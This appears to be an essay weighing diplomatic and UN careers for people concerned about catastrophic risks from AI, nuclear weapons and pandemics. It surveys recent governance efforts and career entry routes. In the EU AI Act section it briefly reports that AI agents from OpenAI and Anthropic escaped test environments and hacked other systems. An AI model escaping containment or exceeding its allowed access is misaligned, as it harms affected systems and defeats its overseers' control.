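Whether the panel keeps that standing depends on how it handles its members' politics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, says such panels need scientists free from political influence and reports that fit political realities. These aims can conflict. Britain asked the panel to publish its rules for weighing evidence and handling disagreements, while China wanted its work to centre on helping poorer countries build up their AI capacity. The preliminary report covers seven areas, including education, culture and child safety. Many governments care more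 about those subjects than about loss of control, so a panel that wants their support will probably keep giving those subjects plenty of space.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) lists governments, technology companies, academics and civil society among those due to attend. Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026) reports from the AI for Good summit in the city that week. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, told the summit that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" and that nobody could create the UN again today. A senior official of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, thought binding global rules were out of reach in the current political climate.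 The second dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

The UN also launched a commission on AI that week, with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. It has no members from the American or Chinese governments, academia or civil society groups. Its job is to widen access to AI, build trust in it and narrow digital divides, goals that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

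Technical standards may be the most promising part of the UN's work on AI. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for testing foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most AI products. At the 2026 summit it helped launch an effort to turn the standard into a working system of tests. Standards are voluntary, but customers and regulators often insist on them, so the people who write a test can decide what counts as a safe product. A state-backed Chinese academy leads the work on testing. Stokel-Walker reports that a Western engineer who chairs an ITU group complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while China had planned and organised its part.

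This looks neglected, at least by Western experts. An AI engineer who can write a good test would probably have more influence in such a group than a generalist would have in the General Assembly. But a test of how well a model answers questions doesn't show whether it will deceive its operators, and nobody has to submit an unreleased model to the ITU.

### Washington, Beijing, Brussels and London

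Meanwhile, the United States and China began dealing with each other directly. Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with making the two countries' discussion of AI more pragmatic. At a second summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents.

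The two governments published slightly different accounts. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI throughout. The disagreement over the name is harmless, but it shows how little the two sides had settled. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

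In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). A week later, the talks had still not taken place, and public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). Trump and Xi then met again in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

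This is fairly strong evidence for the critics of UN careers. The two governments that matter most for AI agreed to talk about its dangers without the UN's help, in the same year that one of them voted against the UN's panel. The people with the best chance of working out the details work for the US Treasury, the White House and their Chinese counterparts. However, the agreement is so far only a promise to talk and to warn, and it depends on two leaders who could lose interest.

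The European Union has gone furthest in making AI companies obey rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. An official in Brussels who knows how to evaluate a model can therefore affect American companies directly, which nobody at the UN can do.

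The Commission's power comes from control of a large market, so it is weakest before a product reaches that market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers the kind of testing in which the agents escaped. An uncontrolled system could do damage from inside a laboratory in California without having any European customers.

People who work at the companies are even closer to the systems. A researcher there can find a fault in a safety test and fix it within days. But managers can overrule the researcher, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is the same dilemma the ten states face. Working at a company is a good way to make that developer more careful, but it has little effect on the least careful developer.

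Britain is trying something in between. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to his office. Britain will chair the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 is a sensible place to try, because it includes both the United States and China and is much smaller than the General Assembly. But it has no permanent secretariat and decides by consensus, and the United States boycotted its 2025 summit in Johannesburg. The compact might also delay stricter rules in Britain. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, as Business Quarter reported in December, so Britain could end up with neither if the G20 talks drag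 on.

### Nuclear weapons after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty could be extended only once, and the two governments had done so in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired without a successor.

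The United States and Russia negotiated New START's limits and later let them lapse. The UN had almost no part in either decision, so someone who wanted to save the treaty had no reason to work in a secretariat.

But someone working in Washington might not have been able to save it either. Both countries had many experienced arms control officials who knew what was about to expire. Even a State Department expert in 2025, who was as close to the decision as any official below the top, could not supply the missing political will. Critics of UN careers are right that great powers make the decisions, but most people who work for a great power don't make those decisions themselves.

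Thomson recommended starting with nuclear weapons, because the great powers have decades of practice at controlling them and can verify limits on them more easily than limits on AI or biology. He hoped that progress there would make agreements on the newer dangers easier. But by late 2026, the United States and Russia had lost their nuclear treaty, while the United States and China were starting to talk about AI. Thomson expected the work to take decades, so this doesn't refute him, but it suggests pursuing agreements on whichever danger politics allows at the time.

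The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a long record that is mixed but probably good. Its members review it about every five years, and they scheduled the latest conference for New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. At these conferences they try to agree on a final document by consensus, so any member can block it. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia rejected a text that mentioned the Ukrainian nuclear plant its troops had occupied.

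Even a successful review conference for the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not replace New START, because its final document would be a political promise with no inspectors of its own. The document can still matter to the many countries that renounced nuclear weapons in return for a promise of disarmament, because they can use it to press the nuclear powers in public. If those countries came to think the bargain worthless, some might eventually leave the treaty. A diplomat from Egypt or Indonesia can do useful work at the conference, but mostly by helping to preserve the existing agreement.

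### Pandemics and American withdrawals

Governments at the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, and none voted against it. The United States had already left the negotiations. The agreement is not yet in force, because countries can sign it only after they adopt its annex on sharing pathogens, and 60 must then ratify it.

The annex is hard to finish because it sets the terms of an exchange. A country that finds a dangerous new virus would quickly send samples and genetic data to a shared system. In return, participating drug companies would reserve a target of 20% of their production of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments for the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it free. Poorer countries want a guarantee before they hand over samples, since many of them waited a long time for Covid-19 vaccines. Countries with large drug industries worry that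 the terms could deter companies from taking part.

Power is much more widely spread here than for nuclear weapons. The next dangerous virus could appear in almost any country, and a few days' delay in reporting it could lead to a great many deaths, so Washington and Beijing can't settle the matter between themselves. A negotiator from a middle-sized country, or a WHO lawyer who finds wording that both sides can accept, could plausibly bring the agreement into force sooner.

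But powerful governments can also bypass the system. Since December 2025 the United States has been signing bilateral health agreements with African governments, beginning with Kenya, and has sought access to samples of dangerous pathogens as part of such deals. A poor country may reasonably prefer money for its clinics now to a share of a future vaccine. If enough countries accept, the United States gets the samples without the obligations in the annex, and drug companies have less reason to join the shared system.

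The United States has left many other bodies. Its withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026. That month Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more international organisations and agreements, 31 of them linked to the UN, including the main climate treaty and the scientific panel that advises on it. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, at the end of 2026. It has kept its veto in the Security Council and its membership of the IAEA, so it has mostly stayed where it has the most control or the most direct security interest.

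These decisions show how exposed the institutions are to one country's elections. The WHO lost its largest donor because of one president's order, and thousands of officials could do nothing about it. Someone who had helped persuade the American government to stay would have done more for the WHO than almost anyone working there.

Withdrawals can be temporary, though. The United States left UNESCO in 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. Trump first tried to leave the WHO in 2020, and President Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office. Both organisations kept working throughout. A young official who joins the WHO now will probably see the American position change several times over a 40-year career. In the meantime, an agreement that covers most of the world's people without the United States is still useful for outbreaks that begin elsewhere.

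### How a few governments wrote the UN Charter

The UN began as a plan by two or three great powers. In January 2026 Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle a transition to very advanced AI, published a case study of how governments created the UN Charter. It is a rough note based on 20 hours of work, and no specialist reviewed it.

According to van der Merwe and Hadshar, the United States and Britain did most of the work on the UN Charter, and they did it before the 1945 San Francisco conference where 50 countries signed it. Leo Pasvolsky, a US State Department official, led the planning from 1939. A subcommittee met 45 times in nine months and gave President Roosevelt a first draft in March 1943. By the end of that year, the draft had a small council with a veto for the great powers, an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court.

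According to the note, the veto itself was close to inevitable, because the US Congress would not have accepted a UN without one and the Soviet Union would also have demanded one. Other parts were less certain. France got its permanent seat largely because Churchill wanted another European power to balance the United States, and France had to be persuaded to accept it. Britain also let the Americans take credit for much of the planning so that the American public would support the result.

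People outside government had limited influence on the UN Charter. The State Department based its main proposal in 1944 on a report by a commission that the historian James Shotwell had founded. At San Francisco, campaigning groups got "education" into the Charter, secured a commission on human rights, and won a formal role for non-governmental organisations. The State Department had chosen which groups to invite, leaving out both isolationists and supporters of world government. The delegations ignored the invited groups' views on the veto and on security.

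If the note is right, the people who most influenced the making of the UN were national officials who had a few years to prepare. This supports working in a powerful government. It also supports writing detailed plans before anyone wants them, because a government that suddenly needs a plan will probably use one that already exists. Gladwyn Jebb, who led the British planning, thought that without agreement among the great powers "no international machine however perfect will ever work".

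### A coalition led by the United States

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies similar thinking to AI. It proposes that a group of democracies together develop AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

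The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to making advanced chips. Members would ban the largest training runs outside the project, which would hire one or more AI companies to do the work. Countries that agreed not to train such systems themselves would get cheap access and part of the profits. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

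The United States would hold 52% of the votes, the other eight founders would share 15%, and later members and cooperating outsiders would hold the rest. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as what rules the AI follows and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders. No major decision could pass without the United States, because everyone else together would have only 48% of the votes. But the United States would need the consent of five other founders, so any four of the other eight could block it. To enforce these rules, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted AI model and a switch that could shut down the data centres.

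The plan gives smaller countries unusual influence, but only over a few decisions. Forethought suggests they form a bloc before approaching the United States, since they could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. If that is right, a Dutch or Japanese diplomat might have more influence over AI than an ambassador from a much larger country that plays no part in making chips.

Forethought also compares the coalition with a UN-led project. It thinks a coalition would be more feasible, less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council, and less likely to make concessions to authoritarian governments. But a coalition would also have less legitimacy and be less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict. That last drawback is serious. A threat to cut China out of AI trade might persuade it either to join or to build its own system as fast as possible.

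Forethought's companion note, *AGI and World Government* (2026), gives a further reason to prefer democracies. It argues that if AI progress becomes fast enough, the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government, whether or not anyone planned it. It also argues that the biggest gain comes from avoiding rule by one person. Moving from one person to a hundred million multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while moving from hundreds of millions to the whole world multiplies it only by ten or so. The arithmetic is right, but it is little guide to whether the billions left out would accept the result, and some of their governments have nuclear weapons.

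Forethought has a lot of doubt about all this. It tentatively considers a coalition the best feasible option, but expects many of the details to be wrong and worries about slow decisions, bureaucracy and concentrated power. It calls the implications in the note on world government "weakly held". Forethought also says in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that it doesn't plan to continue most of this research. The series raises the alternative of the United States pausing its most advanced AI development for a month once AI crossed certain thresholds, and calling other countries together to draft treaties.

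Neither plan fits what the American government said in 2026. Forethought argues that they are still worth working on because opinion could change suddenly, as opinion on the UN did during the Second World War.

### Four routes compared

| Route | Speed | Coverage | Enforcement | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global body | Months for a panel, years for a treaty | Potentially every country, but great powers can stay out | Weak against great powers | Highest |
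| Small coalition | Faster, if members already trust each other | Members, plus outsiders that need their trade | Strong if members control something scarce, such as chips | High among members, doubtful elsewhere |
| Bilateral talks | Very fast or completely stuck, depending on the leaders | Two states, which may own most of the danger | Each can stop complying if the other cheats | Low among countries left out |
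| National law | Often years | One country or market | Strongest, through courts and fines | High at home, low abroad |

National law is slower than its supporters tend to assume. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Governments negotiated the main text of the Pandemic Agreement in less time. However, the Commission can now fine companies, a power the WHO still lacks.

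National law and bilateral talks look more important than global bodies for reducing the risks from AI and nuclear weapons over the next few years. How long this lasts for AI depends on how many developers can build a dangerous system.

Suppose there are eight such developers, five in the United States, two in China and one elsewhere. Each has a 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and good regulation cuts that to 0.5%. Without regulation, the yearly risk is about 15%. An American law alone lowers it to 8%, an agreement between the United States and China to 5%, and a global agreement to 4%. The last step reduces the risk by much less than either of the first two.

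If the technology spreads and another 19 developers appear in other countries, making 20 outside the United States and China, the risk without regulation is 42%. Good rules in the United States and China would lower it only to 36%, while a global agreement would lower it to 13%. The real numbers are unknown, but the pattern should hold for any technology that gets cheaper. Biotechnology has already spread much further than advanced AI, so the great powers can do little by themselves about engineered pathogens, though they can now do a lot about AI.

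A global body can also be useful when only a few countries matter, because rivals may need a neutral inspector. Iran negotiated its 2015 nuclear agreement with six powers and the European Union, but the Security Council endorsed the deal and IAEA inspectors checked whether Iran was complying. Iran would not have let American officials do that job. The United States left the agreement in 2018, even though the inspectors had been reporting that Iran was complying, and the agreement then broke down.

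The United States and China may one day need an international inspectorate for AI, similar to the IAEA. If they agreed to limit the training of dangerous systems, each would want to know what was happening in the other's data centres without letting the other's spies into its own. No international body now has the staff, legal authority or technical methods to inspect them. Engineers at a national laboratory or a university could develop the methods, and officials in both governments would have to ask for them. The governments might then want an inspectorate within months, but the IAEA took decades to learn how to inspect a uranium plant.

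## Who is suited to this work, and can they get in?

If governments created an inspectorate for AI, it would need people who understand data centres and also have the patience for weeks of argument about who may enter them, and few people are good at both. Critics of diplomatic careers argue more broadly that the work suits an unusual kind of person, and that many of the people most worried about catastrophic risk are better at research or starting organisations.

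That is a good reason not to recommend diplomacy to everybody. But if one in twenty of these people would make a good diplomat, those few should still consider it, so the objection is mostly useful for working out who they are.

### What the work rewards

Practitioners largely agree about what the job takes. 80,000 Hours puts patience with bureaucracy first, because many procedures "will feel tedious and irrational". It also lists tact, sound judgement on limited information, and resilience in unfamiliar places. The State Department looks for leadership, composure, curiosity, cultural adaptability and good communication. Andy Weber, who tracked down the uranium in Kazakhstan, stresses listening well and caring more about the mission than about one's career.

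UN staff talk most about how slowly the organisation works. In *What development professionals should know before working at the UN*, a former consultant in Myanmar told Root that decisions needed so many people's approval that they sometimes came too late. Another interviewee took a senior post at UNICEF after more than 25 years in leading development organisations and resigned after 13 months because the culture was so different. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that success in a neighbouring field doesn't guarantee that someone will suit the UN.

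An excellent researcher may do badly at diplomacy for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Researchers try to remove ambiguity, and they get credit for being right. A diplomat may spend a week on a sentence that two governments can each read in their own way, and nobody outside the room will know who wrote it. Researchers are also used to pointing out mistakes in seminars, but a delegate who corrects an ambassador in front of forty others may lose that ambassador's support.

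Start-up founders are used to trying something and changing it the next day if it fails, whereas a diplomatic delegation has to wait for its government to approve a statement. Olvera and Spokojny, former diplomats who recommend the US Foreign Service, think people who like to "move fast and break things" would be better off elsewhere.

Still, Weber would not have found the uranium if he had simply deferred to his superiors. The best diplomats seem to be stubborn about their goals but patient with procedure.

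Exams are not very good at finding such people. According to an analysis published by the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union, the written entrance test on its own is a poor predictor of success as an officer. The evidence was that very few of those who passed the test before 2007 went on to pass the oral assessment. That shows only that the test predicts the next stage badly, but someone with a high score still has little reason to assume that the job will suit them.

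### The US Foreign Service before and after 2025

Olvera and Spokojny (2022) report that 2–3% of applicants get into the Foreign Service, at an average age of 32. Applicants need no particular degree or experience, and recommendations don't affect selection. Older figures from ADST (2016) give a similar rate, with about 20,000 people taking the test each year and 500 to 700 (2.5–3.5%) receiving offers.

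These odds are less discouraging than they look. Almost any adult American can sign up for the test, so many of the 20,000 were probably never serious candidates. Ordinary companies accept an even smaller share of applicants, about 0.4% in Employ's recruitment survey.

New officers have little choice over their first two assignments, which take about four years. They must also spend one or two years on consular work, issuing visas and helping Americans abroad. This work can be worthwhile, but it has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

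The Foreign Service has changed a great deal since Olvera and Spokojny described it. In July 2025 the State Department sent layoff notices to 1,350 employees, about 250 of them Foreign Service officers. Less than ten weeks later it was preparing to train a class of about 99 new officers, according to Government Executive (2025). That September it also ruled that candidates who had passed every stage and were waiting for a job must retake the test. AFSA (2025) objected that this penalised people who had met all the requirements.

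The October 2025 version of the Foreign Service Officer Test added a logic section and dropped the situational judgement section, according to Central Washington University's *Register for the Foreign Service Officer Test (FSOT) by October 16!* (2025). Judgement is one of the traits practitioners value most, so the written test is now probably an even weaker guide to who is suited to the work.

In April 2026 the department announced a further overhaul. CBS News' *State Department overhauls Foreign Service Officer Test* describes the removal of questions that the department said tested support for diversity policies, and the addition of "America First" lectures to new officers' training. The department also abolished the panel that read candidates' essays and CVs before the oral assessment. AFSA's *State Department Reform Plan Raises More Questions Than Answers* (2026) credits that panel with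 spotting candidates who spoke languages such as Chinese or had real international experience. Without the panel, a biologist with an excellent record but a mediocre grasp of American history has a worse chance of getting in.

Candidates now take the written test, which the department is offering quarterly in 2026, and then the oral assessment. After medical and security checks, a final panel considers whether they are suitable. Candidates must be US citizens, at least 20 and under 60, and willing to serve anywhere. The old 3% figure may not reflect anyone's chances under these rules.

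Many of the people who would have trained the newcomers have left. AFSA's *At the Breaking Point* (2025) estimated that as many as one in four members of the Foreign Service had left since January 2025. The Foreign Service has 17,000 members in six agencies, not just diplomats at the State Department, so that would be up to 4,250 people. About 2,000 of them were at USAID, the foreign aid agency that the administration dismantled.

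The losses were heavier among senior diplomats. The Senior Foreign Service, the diplomatic equivalent of generals, shrank from about 1,200 people in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says*.

*Rubio Puts Merit Over Seniority in Foreign Service Shake-Up* (McKinnon, 2026) reported that the State Department had downgraded about 200 senior posts overseas so that more officers could compete for them, and wanted promotion to depend less on seniority. A capable newcomer might therefore reach an important post years earlier. But they would have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from, and foreign governments may take a less senior representative less seriously.

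Mid-career specialists can also get in through the Lateral Entry Pilot Program. For the 2024 round, the State Department (2024) sought applicants with expertise in emerging technologies, global health security and multilateral diplomacy, among other subjects. People who work on AI or pandemics come close to fitting that description.

The 2026 round looks less promising for them. According to AFSA's *State Department's Lateral Entry Recruitment Program Exposes the Absurdity and Waste*, it seeks people who can manage foreign aid and respond to disasters, which is what the dismissed USAID officers used to do. Those officers would have to pass the entrance exam to return. Heckman (2026) noted in *State Department seeks mid-career hires to join its ranks after widespread layoffs* that employees laid off the year before had had little luck getting hired again. An outsider may be competing with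 these former employees, and may also meet some resentment, because AFSA has long opposed lateral entry as unfair to officers who worked their way up.

Landau (2026) announced in October, in *A New Chapter of American Statecraft*, that the department is renewing three fellowships that help students pay for graduate study in return for a period of service. Two of them, the Pickering and the Rangel, have accepted fewer than 50 people a year. Olvera joined through the Pickering, which required five years of service.

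Someone who joins in 2027 will finish their first two assignments in about 2031, under a different president. The politics of 2026 should therefore matter less to a new graduate than to a specialist who hopes to influence policy next year.

### Other ways in

Nationality and age exclude many people from international posts before anyone considers their ability. The University of Cambridge (2025) warns students that international organisations make no exceptions to their entry requirements and screen people out early. Neither Cambridge nor the University of Oxford gives selection rates for the UN's junior programmes. The times to influence in the table are rough estimates of when someone might first affect an important decision.

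| Route | Nationality | Selection | Usual age | Time to influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Service | US citizens | About 3% of test-takers, before the recent changes | 20 to 59; average 32 | 4–5 years for a fair chance, about 20 for senior rank |
| Foreign service of a small state | Its own citizens | Varies | Often twenties | Sometimes the first posting |
| UN Young Professionals Programme | Countries on that year's list | Exam, then a waiting list; rate unclear | Under 32 | Perhaps 10 years |
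| Government-funded junior post | Usually citizens of the country that pays | Varies by country; rate unclear | Usually under 32 | Little during the 2–3 years, except in a tiny unit |
| Mid-career specialist post | Citizens of member states, within quotas | Open competition, often against existing staff | Thirties to fifties | 1–3 years |
| Secondment | Depends on the employer and the host | Often no open competition | Any, usually with experience | Months to 2 years |
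| Outside institute | Usually any, with a work permit | Varies; few posts | Any | Months, but only through officials |

The UN's Young Professionals Programme is for citizens of countries that have too few nationals on its staff. It requires a bachelor's degree but no work experience. Those who pass the exam spend up to three years on a list of candidates for suitable vacancies. Because the UN is cutting posts, a candidate could easily reach the end of the three years without an offer.

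Government-funded Junior Professional Officer posts usually require a master's degree and two years of work experience. Some governments fund people from developing countries as well as their own citizens. Governments can also stop sponsoring these posts, and Cambridge notes that Britain has not sponsored any recently.

Most other entry-level UN jobs require an advanced degree and at least two years' relevant experience, according to Oxford. This favours people who have already worked elsewhere. Andreas Seiter, one of Root's interviewees, was a doctor who worked in the pharmaceutical industry before his employer lent him to the World Bank on a temporary secondment. He later took a permanent post, stayed for 18 years in all, and now advises young people not to hurry into such institutions.

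Stokes (2026), a former British ambassador, is encouraging about mid-career entry in *6 mid-career paths to Multilateral Diplomacy*, although all three of the multilateral posts Stokes held were diplomats' jobs that rarely open to anyone else. Outsiders compete with permanent UN staff, geographic quotas further limit who can be hired, and the cuts have made entry even harder. But Stokes says that multilateral organisations hire many professionals from outside, and that people miss good openings because they don't know about them.

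Small foreign services are easy to overlook. Their diplomats are often promoted faster than American ones, and a government with no expert on engineered pathogens may welcome one.

Outside institutes, such as the Simon Institute, have the fewest formal barriers to entry, but they depend on grants and employ few people. They also have to persuade an official before anything happens, so they suit people who get on well with diplomats and don't mind not being diplomats themselves.

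### What the life costs

US diplomats usually move every two or three years. According to Olvera and Spokojny, people who want to settle in one place burn out quickly. Partners often struggle to find work, and in some countries they cannot legally work at all. American embassies offer spouses some posts, though rarely in their own field, and give unmarried partners little support. The State Department pays for children's schooling, which can cost $30,000 to $65,000 a year for each child. A specialist in Geneva or Vienna can avoid some of these problems by staying in one city for a decade.

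A diplomat also has to carry out instructions. An American diplomat who considered the UN's scientific panel on AI a good idea would still have had to defend the US vote against it in February 2026. Every foreign service expects this, but the United States has made it count for more in tenure and promotion. Fedweek's *‘Fidelity’ to Current Policies Now Part of Foreign Service Evaluations* describes new criteria that include "quickly and completely aligning oneself and one's team" with the government's latest goals.

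Diplomats can still argue for a different policy before the government decides, but arguing is riskier if promotion depends on quick agreement. In AFSA's survey, 77% of respondents called the fidelity rating a major or moderate concern. For somebody who joins mainly to change a government's mind about a neglected danger, this risk may be the most serious drawback.

More than 2,100 members answered the survey, which AFSA ran in August and September 2025. Of these, 98% said morale had fallen since January and 46% reported new obstacles in negotiating with foreign counterparts. Yet 62% would choose the same career again, 32% said maybe and only 6% said no. The sample leaves out diplomats who had already resigned and may be unhappier, but angry members may also have been the most likely to reply.

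Diplomats often can't tell whether they have achieved anything, whereas researchers usually find out when an experiment fails. A diplomat may never learn whether a minister read their cable. Seiter thinks people at international institutions do see results if they stay long enough. That may be true, but someone who has seen none after six years can't easily tell whether to stay or leave.

### Leaving after a few years

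Supporters of diplomatic careers reply that joining needn't be a lifelong commitment. Olvera and Spokojny argue that people who leave after a few assignments will know how governments make security policy and have credibility in Washington. A former officer's security clearance also stays valid for two years, which makes other government jobs easier to get.

Both followed this path. Olvera went on to a research organisation and a group that campaigns for pandemic prevention, and Spokojny founded a think tank that works on foreign policy reform. 80,000 Hours compares former diplomats to congressional aides who become lobbyists, since both keep much of their expertise and influence.

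However, most good jobs build career capital, so the Foreign Service should be compared with the same four years spent elsewhere. An officer who spends up to half of that time on consular work learns how an embassy runs, but someone who spends the four years testing AI models or working for a committee of Congress may learn more about the danger and who makes the decisions. With so many experienced diplomats looking for work, a few years in the Foreign Service may also impress employers less than they did in 2022.

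A few years in diplomacy are probably worth most to somebody who has technical knowledge but lacks experience of government. Seiter recommends building skills outside the UN first, then applying at whatever level those skills justify. Another of Root's interviewees, a UN employee in the Philippines, said it has become easier to move between the UN and the private sector. But that was before the UN's cuts, so anyone who leaves now may not be able to get back in.

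### Will there be time?

A career that takes 15 years to bring influence is of little use if governments make the decisive choices in year five. If there is a fixed chance each year, *p*, that they make those choices, the chance that the choices still lie ahead after *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After 15 years, that is about 46% if *p* is 5% and about 21% if *p* is 10%.

| Years before influence | 5% chance each year | 10% chance each year |
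|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 81% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% |
| 15 | 46% | 21% |
| 25 | 28% | 7% |

So if the yearly chance is 5%, a post that takes 15 years to reach must have about twice the influence of one that takes two years. At 10%, it must have about four times as much. An ambassador to China might well have four times the influence of a technical adviser, but most people who set out to become ambassadors don't succeed, and the United States has only about 200 such posts.

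The odds of promotion matter as much as the wait. Federal News Network reported before the cuts that about a third of new American officers reach the Senior Foreign Service, on a career path of roughly 20 years. After 20 years, 36% of the opportunity remains at the lower rate and 12% at the higher rate. Multiplying these figures by a third gives a new officer about a 12% or 4% chance of reaching senior rank before the decisive choices are made.

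This is too pessimistic in one way. People gain influence gradually, as Olvera and Spokojny's 1% guess for early careers implies, and governments revise their decisions. Someone who joined a foreign ministry in 1975 would have missed the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but could have worked, 22 years later, on the Additional Protocol that strengthened its inspections.

The calculation fits AI best, because a few years of decisions about how to build and control the most capable systems could settle a great deal. Someone who put the yearly chance of losing the opportunity at 20% would expect only 3.5% of it to remain after 15 years. The calculation fits nuclear war much less well, because there is no single decisive moment. Governments will need people who can manage crises as long as the weapons exist, so a diplomat who becomes influential in 2041 can be as useful as one who is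 influential now. Biological weapons are in between, because the technology is spreading but states can keep improving the rules.

### Two candidates

Lucía is 42 and runs a microbiology laboratory in Uruguay. She is too old for the UN's Young Professionals Programme and for most government-funded junior posts, and American lateral entry requires US citizenship. She could apply for a specialist post at the WHO, but she would compete with the many experienced people it has let go.

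Her own government is probably a better place to start. She could offer to advise its delegation to the Biological Weapons Convention, and perhaps attend the meetings as its technical expert. A small country's delegation can propose wording and hold up consensus just as any other delegation can, and a biologist would help it judge which wording is worth proposing. She might be useful within two years, when, on the assumptions above, 81–90% of the opportunity would remain. She could also keep her laboratory and spend only a few weeks a year in Geneva, which would spare her and her family most of the usual burdens.

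Lucía might help improve a system for reviewing new science, or persuade several Latin American governments to support the same proposal, but she can't make Russia or the United States accept inspections. If she enjoys the talks and other delegations start asking her for advice, a secondment or a specialist post becomes more realistic.

Ethan is 22 and has just finished an economics degree in the United States. He can take the Foreign Service test, apply for a fellowship, and enter the UN's exam in any year when the United States is on the list of participating countries. If he joins the Foreign Service at 23, he may have a fair chance of doing policy work at 28 and of reaching senior rank at 43.

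If Ethan is mainly worried about AI, this route is slow. He would probably do better to learn how to evaluate AI models, or to find a junior job close to AI policy in Washington, where he could be useful in two or three years. The Foreign Service will accept him until he is 59, so he can apply later, when he has relevant experience. The UN's programme has an age limit of 32, so he would have to apply to it sooner.

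If Ethan is more worried about war between great powers, the Foreign Service looks much better. Olvera and Spokojny put the chance of an early posting to China at about 15%, usually after a year of full-time Mandarin. An officer who speaks the language and knows Chinese officials will probably still be valuable in twenty years. Ethan should take the test in either case, since preparing for it takes only a few weeks and he can turn down an offer.

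Neither of them needs to commit to a career to find out whether the work suits them. There are cheap ways to test it:

- **An evening:** Take the online practice version of the Foreign Service test. Then read some declassified cables and write one about a local dispute, in two pages, with a recommendation.
- **A few conversations:** Ask one person who stayed in diplomacy and one who left what they did last Tuesday, or in their last week. Their answers will be more informative than stories about crises.
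- **A weekend:** Join a UN simulation and represent a country whose policy seems wrong. Someone who can't bear to argue its case for two days will dislike doing it for years.
- **A week:** Help a think tank or a delegation at a treaty meeting, and stay for the dull sessions.
- **Part-time, from home:** American students can apply to the Virtual Student Federal Service, an internship programme.
- **Two to six months:** Do an internship at the UN, though many are unpaid. The EU takes about 2,000 trainees a year for around five months, mostly with pay.
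- **Six months or more:** Take a short UN contract as a consultant. Cambridge points out that some of these don't require a senior expert, and that some UN bodies have more consultants than staff.

Lucía would learn most from a week in Geneva with her country's delegation, because she already knows the science and needs to find out whether she can stand the negotiations. Ethan doesn't yet know what he is good at, so he should try an internship in a government office and a few months of technical work before choosing between them.
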